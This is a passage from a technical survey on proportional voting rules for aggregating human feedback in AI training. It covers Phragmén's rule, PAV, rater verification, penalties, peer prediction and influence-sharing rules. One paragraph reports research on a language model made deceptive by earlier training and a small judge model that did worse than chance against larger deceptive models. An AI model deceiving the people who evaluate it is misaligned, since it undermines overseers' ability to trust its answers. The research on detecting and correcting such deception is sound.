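Phragmén's rule has the same weakness. Suppose 21 participants fill two seats: five approve b and d, three approve c and d, three approve only b, four approve only c, and six approve only a. Perspectives b and d have eight supporters each, c has seven, and a has six. If everyone reports truthfully, b wins the first seat on an alphabetical tie-break and c wins the second at time 1/7. If one supporter of a falsely adds d, then d has nine supporters and wins the first seat at time 1/9. Three of c's supporters spend their credit on d, which delays c until time 0.190, so a wins the second seat at time 0.185. A developer using either rule would have to catch both kinds of lie.

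### When only some false ballots are possible

Economists usually consider only procedures in which each person does best by reporting honestly, and they justify this with the revelation principle. If a procedure gives a good result even though people lie predictably, the designer can build those lies into the rules so that honest reports produce the same result.

In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) asked when this principle still holds if the reports people can make depend on the truth. It holds if, whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. A system that blocks only false approvals meets this condition. For example, someone who accepts a, b and c can report only a and b, someone who accepts a and b can report only a, and someone who accepts all three can also report only a.

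A system that catches large omissions but misses small ones doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a developer reserves places on a panel for people who accept at most two of three principles, and everyone wants a place. The developer notices when someone omits two principles but not when they omit one. If it admits everyone who reports one or two, people who accept all three will get in by omitting one. If it admits only those who report one, people who accept two will get in by omitting one, but people who accept all three would have to omit two and would be caught. The second procedure selects exactly the right people, but those who accept two principles have to lie to get in.

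A developer with this sort of monitoring therefore can't assume that the best procedure is one that gives people no reason to misreport. Finding the best one may also be impractical. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with only two outcomes and people who all want the same thing.

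In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018), a designer only needs to detect or prevent the misreports that someone would prefer to honesty. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) applies a similar idea to voting with evidence, where the organiser checks a participant whenever their claim is decisive. Under PAV, a developer could count the ballots first and then check only the participants who could have changed the committee by omitting approvals. With 20 seats, if the winning committee's PAV score is more than about seven points above every other committee's, no single ballot could have changed the result, and the developer can skip the checks.

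This would miss an organised bloc, because if 250 participants drop the same perspective when 200 would have been enough to change the result, none of them is decisive alone.

Checking a few people thoroughly may be better than checking everyone imperfectly. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) reports that earlier work found partial verification "essentially useless" for designing truthful procedures, so it studies checks on selected participants instead. Without checks, no truthful procedure for general voting, even one that uses lotteries, can guarantee more than 1/m of the best possible total satisfaction, where m is the number of options. With selective checks and a rough estimate of that best total, a lottery can come as close to it as the designer wants. These results concern total satisfaction, not proportionality, and they require a check that reveals what the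 person really wants.

### What a developer can observe in feedback work

Companies can't look up which principles a rater accepts, so they rely on indirect evidence. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two common methods. In the first, an expert judges some of the same answers as the rater, and the company measures how often the rater agrees with the expert. In the second, the rater sees some questions twice without warning, and the company checks whether the rater gives the same answer both times.

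The expert method works poorly for preferences because a careful rater may disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers per rater even an ideal test would need to tell careful raters from less careful ones. On three of four preference datasets, the number was about 100 to 500. A company that checked that many answers from someone who produces 1,000 a week might as well hire the experts to do the rating. On the fourth dataset, where most choices were clear, far fewer were enough.

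Repeating a question compares raters with their own earlier answers, so disagreement between people doesn't affect the result. But even careful raters sometimes contradict themselves. If they do so on 5% of repeated questions, about 40% of them will contradict themselves at least once in ten such questions. A rater who answers at random contradicts themselves on about half of them. Flagging raters with at least three contradictions in ten would catch about 95% of random raters and only about 1% of careful ones.

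Companies can also include "golden questions", whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offered 90 people a bonus for getting all of them right. Half the participants got golden questions that were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, while the other half got ones whose text told them which response to select. In both groups, people who passed were more accurate on the remaining questions, but the ordinary comparisons were better at separating good raters from bad ones.

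These methods are good at catching careless raters but not strategic ones. A free-rider who leaves a popular principle off the ballot can do so again when the developer repeats the question. They may also answer every golden question correctly, since they are paying close attention.

Developers have less control over feedback from ordinary users, who write their own prompts and don't have to answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random, who should choose each model about half the time.

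But a user who sincerely likes both models equally also chooses each about half the time. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's average appeal is known and the same for all users, and they suggest grouping users where this fails. Without such groups, the filter could exclude users with minority tastes before their votes are counted, which would be a serious problem for a developer who wants proportional representation.

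Comparing a participant's ballot with their own ratings would give the most direct evidence of an omission. Someone who leaves "admit uncertainty" off the ballot but consistently prefers answers that admit it may be free-riding. But they may have been honest in both tasks. They might like those particular answers without wanting a general rule, or they might have changed their mind, for example if they rated answers in March and voted in June. Asking them to explain the difference doesn't rule out free-riding, because a free-rider can also claim to have changed their mind.

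### How large a penalty must be

Let g be the value of what a participant gains from a false ballot, p the probability that the developer detects it, and F the penalty. If the participant keeps the gain even when caught, lying is worth g − pF. Honesty is therefore best when

pF ≥ g.

To deter a lie that has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty has to be at least ten times the gain from lying. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) uses fines of this kind and lets the chance of detection depend on the lie and on everyone else's reports.

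Honest participants also face a penalty if the test sometimes flags them by mistake. If this happens with probability f, honesty costs them fF on average, so the condition becomes

(p − f)F ≥ g.

Suppose a developer wants to find participants who secretly accept the principle "admit uncertainty" but left it off their ballots. The developer shows everyone who left it off ten pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer admits uncertainty and the other doesn't. The developer flags anyone who picks the first kind at least eight times. A participant who accepts the principle and picks that kind of answer 80% of the time has a 68% chance of being flagged, compared with 5.5% for an indifferent participant, who picks it half the time.

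If a free-rider is sure to gain a seat worth $50 to them, the fine must be at least $50/(0.68 − 0.055), or about $80. Suppose 20 participants hide their approval of the principle and another 600 leave it off because they are indifferent. The test would flag about 14 free-riders and 33 honest participants, so about 70% of the people fined would have done nothing wrong.

The fine for omissions also gives honest participants a reason to lie, because an indifferent participant can avoid an average loss of about $4.40 by falsely approving the principle. The problem grows if the developer tests more principles. An indifferent participant who did not approve ten of them would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm.

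When a rater has less to gain from lying, a much smaller fine is enough to deter it. In the earlier example, the rater expected to gain 0.8% of a seat, worth 40 cents, so a fine of about 64 cents would be enough. The developer could impose it by withholding a small bonus, but this rater probably wouldn't have bothered to lie anyway. Deterring an advocacy group that has worked out how to win a seat takes a large fine, and if its members take part without pay, the developer has nothing to withhold.

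The calculation also assumes that free-riders don't know about the test. If they do, they can answer as an indifferent person would, which lowers p to f, and then no fine is large enough. A developer could collect the ratings before announcing the vote, but this would work less well each time the developer asked the same people.

Correcting ballots would be gentler than imposing fines. *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (2012) considers payment rules that use verified information without punishing people who misreported. Similarly, a developer could restore an omitted approval and recount the votes. But free-riders would then lose nothing if caught and still gain a seat if not, so they would have an incentive to lie unless detection was certain. Combining the correction with a fine would deter them with a smaller fine than a fine alone would require. If there are no false alarms, the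 fine needed is (1 − p)g/p, where p is the probability of detection and g is the gain from an undetected lie.

Discarding the whole ballot may not deter free-riders either. In the earlier election with five participants, the last one truly approves a, b and d but reports only d. If the developer discards this ballot, PAV still selects abc from the other four. The participant gets a and b, which is what an honest ballot would have given them, so misreporting again carried no risk.

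### Rewarding honest raters

Payment can at least encourage raters to be careful. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for reaching a target with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, looking at how far each falls short of the result the company would get if it could observe quality perfectly. Checking ten times as many answers reduces this shortfall about tenfold under steadily rising pay, but only slightly more than threefold under the bonus.

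Developers can also reward honesty with more influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a platform asks workers questions such as whether a road is congested. It later checks their answers and gives accurate workers more weight in future rounds, which makes truthful reports their best choice. Traffic detectors, of which California has nearly 40,000, could supply the correct answers about roads, but no similar source exists for a principle about religion. A developer could treat the majority's opinion as the correct answer instead, but this would steadily reduce the influence of minorities.

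Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others, so it doesn't need a correct answer to compare them with. The method is based on the assumption that a person's own opinion gives some information about what other people think. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a version for the comparisons used in RLHF.

In their scheme, one rater compares answers A and B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater picks A, they earn two units of pay when the second picks C over B and the third picks A over C. They lose two units when both make the opposite choice, and otherwise get nothing. Picking B reverses the gains and losses. If the first rater prefers A to B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so they should expect the other two to reject B and choose A more often than the reverse. Suppose they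 think each of the other two has a 60% chance of choosing this way. Picking A then earns 0.4 units on average, and picking B loses 0.4.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. They also tested the scheme on data on sushi and music preferences, and honesty still paid better than misreporting, although the data didn't fit their assumptions perfectly. Peer prediction can therefore work for matters of taste, where there is no right answer.

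Developers can also use peer prediction to train models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward a model's answer according to how much it helps another model predict others' answers. This training recovered most of the lost truthfulness in an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. When a small model judged the answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

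Those experiments measured accuracy on questions with known answers. The basic theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. They prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if there are many participants and predictors and all their beliefs come from the same broad population.

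Disagreements about values cause a further problem, because people often know that they are in a minority. Suppose a rater prefers A to B but knows that most people prefer B, and expects a 60% chance that each of the other raters fits the second pattern. Picking A then loses 0.4 units on average and picking B earns 0.4, so the scheme rewards the rater for hiding their opinion. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all the answers look equally promising before anyone compares them. Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. A minority opinion can then earn a reward, but each rater has to do more work.

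Peer prediction schemes usually assume that raters care only about their pay. A rater who also cares about the committee will compare the pay they lose by lying with the seat they might gain. In the 60% example, a lie costs 0.8 units, so the unit would have to be $62.50 to offset a seat worth $50. An honest rater could then lose $125 on a single comparison. If the rater stands to gain only 40 cents, a unit of 50 cents would be enough, and the most they could lose is $1.

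Whether raters have reason to be honest also depends on how a developer turns scores into money. Most schemes make honesty best for a rater's average score, but a rater who gets a bonus only above some threshold may prefer a riskier strategy with a lower average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) finds that no existing scheme naturally gives honest raters at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as any other strategy would, unless strong assumptions hold. It presents a scheme that does so for questions with two possible answers. Whether a principle is acceptable can be asked as such a question, but no experiment appears to have used the scheme with approval ballots.

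## Using Phragmén's rule across training prompts

The elections described so far select a set of perspectives once, before training begins. A developer could instead hold a small vote on every training prompt. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes linking these votes with Phragmén's rule. Each prompt is a round in which raters approve the answers they like and one answer wins. The rule tracks how often each rater has approved the winner, and those who have rarely done so count for more in the next round. The developer then trains a reward model on the results.

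The proposal responds to a method from Conitzer and colleagues, in which several raters rank the answers to a prompt and the developer combines their rankings before training. That method treats every prompt separately, so the same majority can win each time.

### Ten raters and emojis

Peters's example concerns emojis. Suppose ten raters judge ten prompts, each with one plain answer and one answer with emojis. Six raters always approve the plain answer, and four always approve the one with emojis. A separate majority vote on each prompt selects the plain answer every time.

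In the load version of Phragmén's rule, the supporters of a winning answer share a load of 1, and the answer that would leave its supporters with the smaller load wins. Each win for a plain answer adds 1/6 to the load of each of its six supporters, and each win for an emoji answer adds 1/4 to the load of each of its four supporters.

| Prompt | Load on each of the six if plain wins | Load on each of the four if emojis win | Winner |
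|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | plain |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | emojis |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | plain |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | plain (tie-break) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | emojis |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | plain |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | emojis |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | plain |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | plain (tie-break) |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | emojis |

Emojis win on four prompts out of ten, and every rater ends with a load of exactly 1.

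The calculation differs from the committee version only when an answer's supporters include someone who already carries a heavy load, which can happen because new answers appear with every prompt. The rule then shares the new load among the other supporters. If one supporter carries a load of 1 and three carry nothing, the three take 1/3 each and the first takes nothing more.

### What a minority can count on

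In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) proved that Phragmén's rule meets a version of PJR for repeated decisions, originally called strong PJR. A group agrees on a prompt if all its members approve some common answer. If at least ℓ · n/k of the n raters agree on k prompts, then on at least ℓ prompts someone in the group must approve the winning answer. So if 300 of 1,000 raters agree on all 10,000 prompts, they are guaranteed such a winning answer on at least 3,000. If they agree on only 500 prompts, they are guaranteed one on at least 150.

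To see why, suppose a group of s raters is due ℓ prompts but gets fewer.

- The group then carries a total load of at most ℓ − 1. On any prompt where its members agree, their common answer would bring them to at most ℓ/s each.
- If another answer wins such a prompt, its supporters must also end up at ℓ/s or less. Over all the prompts on which the group agrees and loses, each outsider therefore takes on at most ℓ/s.
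- There are n − s outsiders, so together they take on at most (n − s)ℓ/s, which is no more than k − ℓ.
- But the group has lost at least k − ℓ + 1 of these prompts, and each created a load of 1, so this is impossible.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that a group wins on the prompts where it disagrees with other raters, because wins on any prompts count toward it. Suppose all 1,000 raters agree on 9,500 prompts but split 700 to 300 on the other 500, which are about religion. The 300 have already approved 9,500 winners, so strong PJR doesn't require that they win any of the religion prompts.

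Phragmén's rule still gives the minority about 150 of the other 500 prompts, because everyone carries the same load after the 9,500 shared prompts. PAV meets a stronger guarantee based on EJR, but it counts shared wins against the minority, as it does in committee elections, and here it would give all 500 to the majority.

Phragmén's rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on the order of the prompts. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, seven raters judge seven prompts. Five of them always agree. The other two share a favourite answer on the first two prompts but agree with nobody on the rest. The five win the first five prompts, and the two then get one prompt each. Giving the two their shared answer on the first two prompts would have given each of them two wins and still left the five with five. Phragmén's rule would have produced this better outcome if the shared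 prompts had come last and ties favoured the five. Whoever sets the order therefore has some influence over the result, so a developer should probably shuffle the prompts.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way. The closest experiment uses the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each person answered only about 13 questions, too few to model individual views, so Chandak and colleagues treated countries as voters. They fitted a separate preference model for each of 197 countries, using that country's responses. For comparison, they fitted a single model to 100 responses from every country.

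They then created 100 rounds with 100 options each, drawn from the options on which the country models disagreed most. Each country model approved its top option. The combined model didn't vote, but simply chose the option it scored highest. Peters presented these results in a 2024 talk:

| Method | Average share of rounds won | Share won by a country at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
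| Most approvals in each round | 59% | 3% | 0.34 |
| Combined model | 58% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Phragmén's rule | 49% | 9% | 0.18 |
| PAV | 51% | 10% | 0.16 |

A country wins a round if its model approved the chosen option. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally wins are spread across countries, and it is 0 when every country wins equally often. Compared with majority voting, Phragmén's rule roughly halved this inequality but lowered the average country's win rate by ten percentage points.

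The size of this benefit is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, the Gini coefficient was 0.16 under majority voting and 0.15 under Phragmén's rule. The share at the 25th percentile rose from 36% to 38%, while the average fell from 83% to 75%. Phragmén's rule therefore lowered the average substantially for very little extra equality. Majority voting already gave the average country its first choice in 83% of rounds, so there was much less disagreement than in the same researchers' simulations with clearly separate groups of voters. In those simulations, majority voting often left the bottom quarter with almost nothing, and the proportional rules helped a great deal.

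The finding about the combined model is more relevant to RLHF. Although the model had equal data from every country, it made the same choice as majority voting in 84% of rounds. A developer therefore can't make a reward model proportional just by recruiting a balanced set of raters.

### Ranked answers

Raters often rank answers instead of approving them. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) starts with an example in which half the raters always prefer the most concise answer, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. A ranking doesn't show which answers a rater finds acceptable. One rater may like their second choice almost as much as their first, while another may accept only the first.

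This approach treats each rater's top few answers as approved and requires a single sequence of winners that is proportional wherever the approval cutoff is set. How much a rule can guarantee depends on how freely the cutoff can vary.

| Where the line falls | Groups that agree on every prompt | Groups that agree on only some prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At the same rank for all raters and prompts | PJR, using the number of prompts | PJR, using all the rankings in advance |
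| At the same rank for all raters, but different ranks for different prompts | PJR, using the number of prompts | Sometimes impossible |
| At a different rank for each rater and prompt | Sometimes impossible | Sometimes impossible |

No version of EJR can always be satisfied, even for the simplest kind of line. A rule that does not use the number of remaining prompts cannot guarantee even JR for every position of the line. Phragmén's rule does not use this number, so simply running the rule on rankings would not be enough.

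The results are better when raters have few answers to choose from. If no more than three answers receive first-place votes on any prompt, a fast rule can guarantee PJR even when the line varies by rater and prompt. With four, this can be impossible. Standard RLHF stays within this limit because it shows two answers at a time, but OpenAI's public-input project asked people to rank four. A developer could avoid the problem by showing only three answers.

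### Withholding approval

Like the committee version, this method rewards free-riding. The earlier election with five participants also applies here, with two prompts replacing the first two seats. All five raters approve the winning answers to those prompts, then split three to two on a third. If everyone is honest, the majority of three wins the third prompt.

If one of the two withholds approval on the first two prompts, the same answers still win, but this free-rider carries none of the load. The answer the two favor then wins the third prompt, so the free-rider likes all three winning answers instead of two.

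Whether free-riding works depends on its timing. If the free-rider withholds approval on the first prompt but approves the second winner honestly, the rule gives them more of the second load, so that all five carry 2/5, as they would after honest votes. The free-rider then has no advantage left for the contested third prompt. Withholding approval only on the second prompt leaves some advantage, but not enough to win the third. A free-rider therefore has to guess when a close vote is coming, and raters rarely know which prompts they will see next.

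Pairwise comparisons also make free-riding more blatant, because a rater who must pick one of two answers can only free-ride by choosing the one they think is worse. If several raters do this on the same prompt, the worse answer may win.

Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule for repeated decisions can be strategyproof. If every prompt has the same answers and ballots, the prompts are equivalent to seats that one perspective can win repeatedly, so Delemazure and colleagues' impossibility result applies.

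*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, by Martin Lackner, Jan Maly and Oliviero Nardi, studies Thiele rules and rules that give extra weight to the least satisfied voters, both when issues are decided together and when they are decided in sequence. It shows that voters can gain by free-riding under every one of these rules except the one that selects the most popular option on each issue.

Their finding that free-riding can backfire under sequential rules doesn't cover Phragmén's rule, but a small example shows that it can backfire there too. Six raters judge four prompts, and ties go against rater 1. On the last two prompts, the raters not listed approve neither answer. The table shows the load each side's supporters would have if their side won, with rater 1's side first.

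| Prompt | Supporters of each answer | Rater 1 is honest | Rater 1 withholds approval on prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six approve one answer | 0.17: wins | 0.20 for the other five: still wins |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 against 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 against 0.50: loses the tie | 0.47 against 0.53: wins |
| 3 | 1, 2 against 4, 5 | 0.67 against 1.00: wins | 0.97 against 0.70: loses |
| 4 | 1, 3 against 4, 6 | 0.92 against 1.00: wins | 0.97 against 0.95: loses |

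Rater 1 likes three of the four winners when voting honestly, but only two when free-riding. The early win on prompt 2 adds to the loads of rater 1 and both allies, so their opponents have the advantage on the next two prompts.

Working out whether free-riding will help is also hard. Lackner, Maly and Nardi prove that the problem is NP-complete for sequential PAV and many similar rules, even for a voter who knows every ballot on every future issue. A rater without that information can only guess. But free-riding helped more often than it hurt in their simulations, so a rater willing to take the risk may still try it.

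### Raters who see only a few prompts

In the emoji example, all ten raters judge all ten prompts. In practice, each rater sees only a small part of the data. Suppose 1,000 raters judge 20,000 prompts, with five raters per prompt, so that each rater sees 100. The 400 who like emojis never all judge the same prompt, so they don't formally agree on any prompt as a group, and strong PJR gives them no guarantee.

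Phragmén's rule might still help, because the 400 would lose often at first and their low loads would help them win later. But this requires the same raters to vote on multiple prompts. If every rater saw only one prompt, they would all vote with a load of zero and the rule would be ordinary majority voting. How many prompts each rater needs to see appears to be an open question. Peters also notes that the dataset must record who gave each rating, so that the developer can link each person's answers across prompts.

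A developer could fill the gaps by training a model of each rater and using its predictions as that rater's votes on every prompt. This is known as virtual democracy, and the Moral Machine experiment is an example. Its roughly 13 answers per person were too few to model each person separately, and grouping people by country hides minorities within each country. The developer would also have to decide which groups to use, as with the districts discussed earlier.

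### Mistakes that look like minority views

A rater's choice between two answers often mixes values with judgements of quality. For example, one answer may have a friendlier tone while the other gets a date right. Peters raises this as a conceptual problem. It could be especially harmful under Phragmén's rule, which gives more influence to raters who keep losing, whether they lose because they hold a minority view or because they are careless or wrong.

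Suppose nine raters always choose the correct answer and one always chooses the wrong one. After nine correct answers have won, each of the nine raters has a load of 1 and the tenth has none. On the next prompt, another correct answer would raise the nine raters' loads to 1.11 each, while the wrong answer would raise the tenth rater's load only to 1, so the wrong answer wins. The rule therefore chooses the wrong answer on one prompt in ten, whereas majority voting would always choose the correct one.

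In several RLHF projects that Peters cites, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. To handle this disagreement, the developer could ask separately about each answer's accuracy and about raters' preferences, settle accuracy by majority or expert review, and use Phragmén's rule only among the answers that pass. This would work for disputes about emojis, but less well for many disputes about medicine or politics, which are partly about what is true.

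### From selected answers to a trained model

Peters also warns that proportionality could go "missing" when the developer fits the reward model or trains the language model on it. The emoji example suggests this is likely. Phragmén's rule selects plain answers on 60% of prompts and emojis on 40%, but the prompts' order, not their content, determines which ones get emojis, so the reward model has no pattern to learn. It scores plain answers slightly higher, as it would with ordinary pooled feedback, and a language model trained to get the highest score then writes plain answers every time.

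Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Suppose it starts by using emojis half the time. In the standard formula, the odds of a plain answer after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, plain answers make up 60% of the output, as intended. With β = 0.1, they make up 98%. Training the language model to imitate the selected answers directly, without a reward model, should better preserve the 40% of answers with emojis, though no experiment appears to have compared the two approaches.

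Building the scoring model differently might also help. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed scoring formula can be proportional over many decisions. They assume that each person scores items by a weighted sum of features, and that the developer already knows everyone's weights. The usual method averages these weights. If 60% of people want the exact opposite of what the other 40% want, averaging produces the majority's rankings, which never agree with the minority's.

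Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. With a 60/40 split between opposite directions, the result lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting rankings agree with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the rankings agree with every group at least in proportion to its size.

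For emojis, though, this would be an odd compromise. A direction 72 degrees from "no emojis" puts about three times as much weight on some unrelated feature, such as length, as on emojis. Much of the agreement with each side is therefore coincidental. A formula that ignored emojis would agree with each side on half of all pairs, so the minority would do better under it than under the angular mean.

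In tests on three sets of real preferences, people's weights were similar enough that the ordinary average also worked well. The angular mean did substantially better only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more. A rule that could adjust its decisions from one batch to the next did better still, so replacing the votes with even a good fixed formula worsens the results.

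## Giving perspectives shares of influence instead of seats

Phragmén's rule can divide contested prompts 60 to 40 because it tracks what each rater has already won, but free-riders exploit that record. A developer could instead give each perspective a share of influence, which doesn't require the record. The share might be a fraction of the training examples, the weight of one reward model among several, or the probability that the model answers in a certain way. Peters's theorem about committees doesn't apply to shares, because it depends on whole seats.

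### Random dictatorship

The simplest rule for assigning shares is random dictatorship, which picks one participant by lottery, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that participant's report. With 1,000 participants and equal chances, each controls 0.1% of the influence. If 400 of them want the model to set out both sides of moral questions, that perspective gets 40%. The developer can add up the shares instead of holding a lottery.

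A participant gains nothing by lying, because their report decides only what happens to their own 0.1%, and an honest report puts all of it where they want it. Under PAV and Phragmén's rule, supporting a popular perspective reduces a participant's influence over the remaining seats. But a participant's influence under random dictatorship stays the same whatever the others choose, so they have no reason to hide their support.

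In the earlier example with nine participants, five approved a, b and c, four approved only d, and AV did not select d. Random dictatorship gives d 44% of the influence. The other five participants keep the remaining 56%, and they can't increase that share by splitting one concern into three sentences.

### Where a participant's share goes

When a participant approves several perspectives, the conditional utilitarian rule gives their share of influence to the one with the most approvals overall, or splits it equally among those tied for the most. Duddy proposed the rule in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (2015), and Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin worked out its properties in *Fair mixing* (2017).

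The table applies the rule to five ballots from *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022). Perspective a has three approvals, and b, c and d have two each.

| Participant | Approves | Where their 20% goes | Total share of approved perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | a | 70% |
| 2 | b, d | b and d, 10% each | 30% |
| 3 | a, d | a | 70% |
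| 4 | a | a | 60% |
| 5 | b, c | b and c, 10% each | 30% |

The result is 60% for a, 20% for b, and 10% each for c and d. Everyone gets at least the 20% they control.

The rule is strategyproof if participants care only about the total in the last column. An honest ballot always sends a participant's own share to something they approve. Each approval also raises a perspective's count, which can attract other people's shares, but this helps the participant only if they truly approve of that perspective. Leaving a popular perspective off the ballot makes others' shares less likely to go to it and gains the participant nothing. However, if participant 3 likes d much more than a, they have a reason to leave a off, just as under AV.

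The division is fair but wasteful. Moving 10% from c to a and 10% from d to b would raise participant 4's total from 60% to 70% without changing anyone else's. This works because every participant approves exactly one of a and b, and everyone except participant 4 also approves exactly one of c and d.

The drawback of this improvement is that it gives perspective *a* 70% of the influence, although the three participants who approve it control only 60%. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) notes that the rule's result cannot be improved if each participant's share must go to perspectives they approve.

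The waste can be greater in larger groups. According to a bound in *Fair mixing*, no other division could give every one of 24 participants more than about 1.4 times what the rule gives them. With 1,000 participants the limit is about 3.7, and an example in the paper comes close to it. In the example, 900 people each put their 0.1% on a perspective that 11 people approve, passing over others that ten approve. None of the other 899 approve the perspective each person chooses, but all ten supporters of each less popular perspective are among the 900. The 900 would therefore do much better by backing the less popular perspectives. The example needs 1,801 perspectives, and in simulations with few participants the waste was consistently low.

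The same paper proves that the rule is always efficient with up to three perspectives or up to four participants, so a developer dividing influence among three reward models could have efficiency, fairness and strategyproofness together. The rule is also efficient whenever the perspectives can be ordered along a line so that each participant approves an unbroken stretch of it. Nobody has to fix this order before the vote, as they would with committees, because the rule is strategyproof for all ballots.

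### Why some waste is unavoidable

A division is efficient if no other division gives one participant more without giving another less. In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005), Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule that treats all participants alike and all perspectives alike can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing everyone at least 1/n. Their proof requires at least five participants and 17 perspectives. They also conjectured that this would remain impossible even if the rule only had to guarantee everyone more than zero, and Brandl and colleagues proved this in 2021.

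Part of their result has a short proof using the ballots in the table. Suppose a rule treats all participants alike and all perspectives alike, is efficient, and gives everyone something.

- If we swap the names c and d in the table, we get the same five ballots from different people. The rule must therefore give c and d equal shares. If these were above zero, moving influence from c to a and from d to b would help participant 4 and hurt nobody. So c and d get nothing, and a and b get everything.
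- Now suppose participant 2 truly approves a and b, and everyone else's ballot stays the same. With honest ballots, b and c are now interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Participant 5 approves only those two, so both shares must be above zero. Since c has some of the influence, participant 2 gets less than 100%.
- If participant 2 falsely reports b and d, the ballots are those in the table again. Then a and b get everything, and participant 2 gets 100%.

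With at least six participants and four perspectives, the conflict remains even for rules that favour some participants or perspectives. Brandl and colleagues used a SAT solver to find the proof, which goes through 386 profiles.

The conflict also remains if participants can only drop approvals, at least for rules that treat all participants equally and all perspectives equally. The conflict disappears if participants can only add false approvals. The egalitarian rule, which makes the smallest total as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, is efficient, gives everyone at least 1/n, and never rewards a false approval. As with committees, a developer who could catch every omission would therefore have more options. But the egalitarian rule ignores how many participants cast the same ballot, so 400 participants with identical ballots get no more than one participant with that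 ballot would.

### Accepting a limited gain from lying

A developer who wants efficiency and fairness could use the Nash product rule, which chooses the shares that maximize the product of all participants' totals. For the ballots in the table, it gives 60% to a and 40% to b. The rule isn't strategyproof. If participant 2 truly approves a and b, an honest ballot gives them a total of 87%, but falsely reporting b and d raises it to 100%. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the same lie would reduce their total from 90% to 80%.

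In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved that under the Nash product rule, a participant can't more than double their total by submitting a false ballot. If a group lies together, at least one member's total will at most double. Under PAV, by contrast, a participant can go from one approved seat to all 20 by dropping one approval.

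The Nash product rule guarantees that if 30% of participants approve the same perspective, their totals average at least 30%, and likewise for groups of other sizes. No rule with this guarantee can have a smaller limit, because under every such rule a participant can sometimes come arbitrarily close to doubling their total.

In simulations of the Nash product rule, at least one participant could gain by lying in almost every election, but never by much. The rule is a good choice for a developer whose participants dislike lying or don't know how others voted. Existing evidence suggests that the conditional utilitarian rule is safer against an organised campaign, although it guarantees only that no individual can gain by lying alone.

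### One model in place of a lottery

Training a separate model for every rater and drawing one at random for each question would be expensive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace this lottery. They again assume that values are weighted sums of features, and that these features stay fixed during training.

A model's impact is a list of numbers, one for each feature, showing how much of that feature the model's choices deliver on average, compared with choosing between two answers by coin toss. To get a rater's benefit from the model, we multiply each number by the rater's weight for that feature and add up the results. A lottery between models has the average of their impacts. The set of possible impacts is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, so a single model can deliver the lottery's impact, or at least approach it.

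Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer plain answers and 40 prefer ones with emojis, and a model chooses between the two. If it scores plain answers 0.405 higher, the standard formula makes it choose them 60% of the time, the same as the lottery. If all 100 raters preferred plain answers, the lottery would always choose them. A single model using the standard formula could only approach this result as the gap in scores grew, because the formula always gives the other answer some chance.

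The single model gives each rater the same average benefit as the lottery, but it may not match the lottery's choices on each prompt. With few features and many prompts, it might choose one answer 70% of the time where the raters split 60 to 40, and offset the difference on other prompts.

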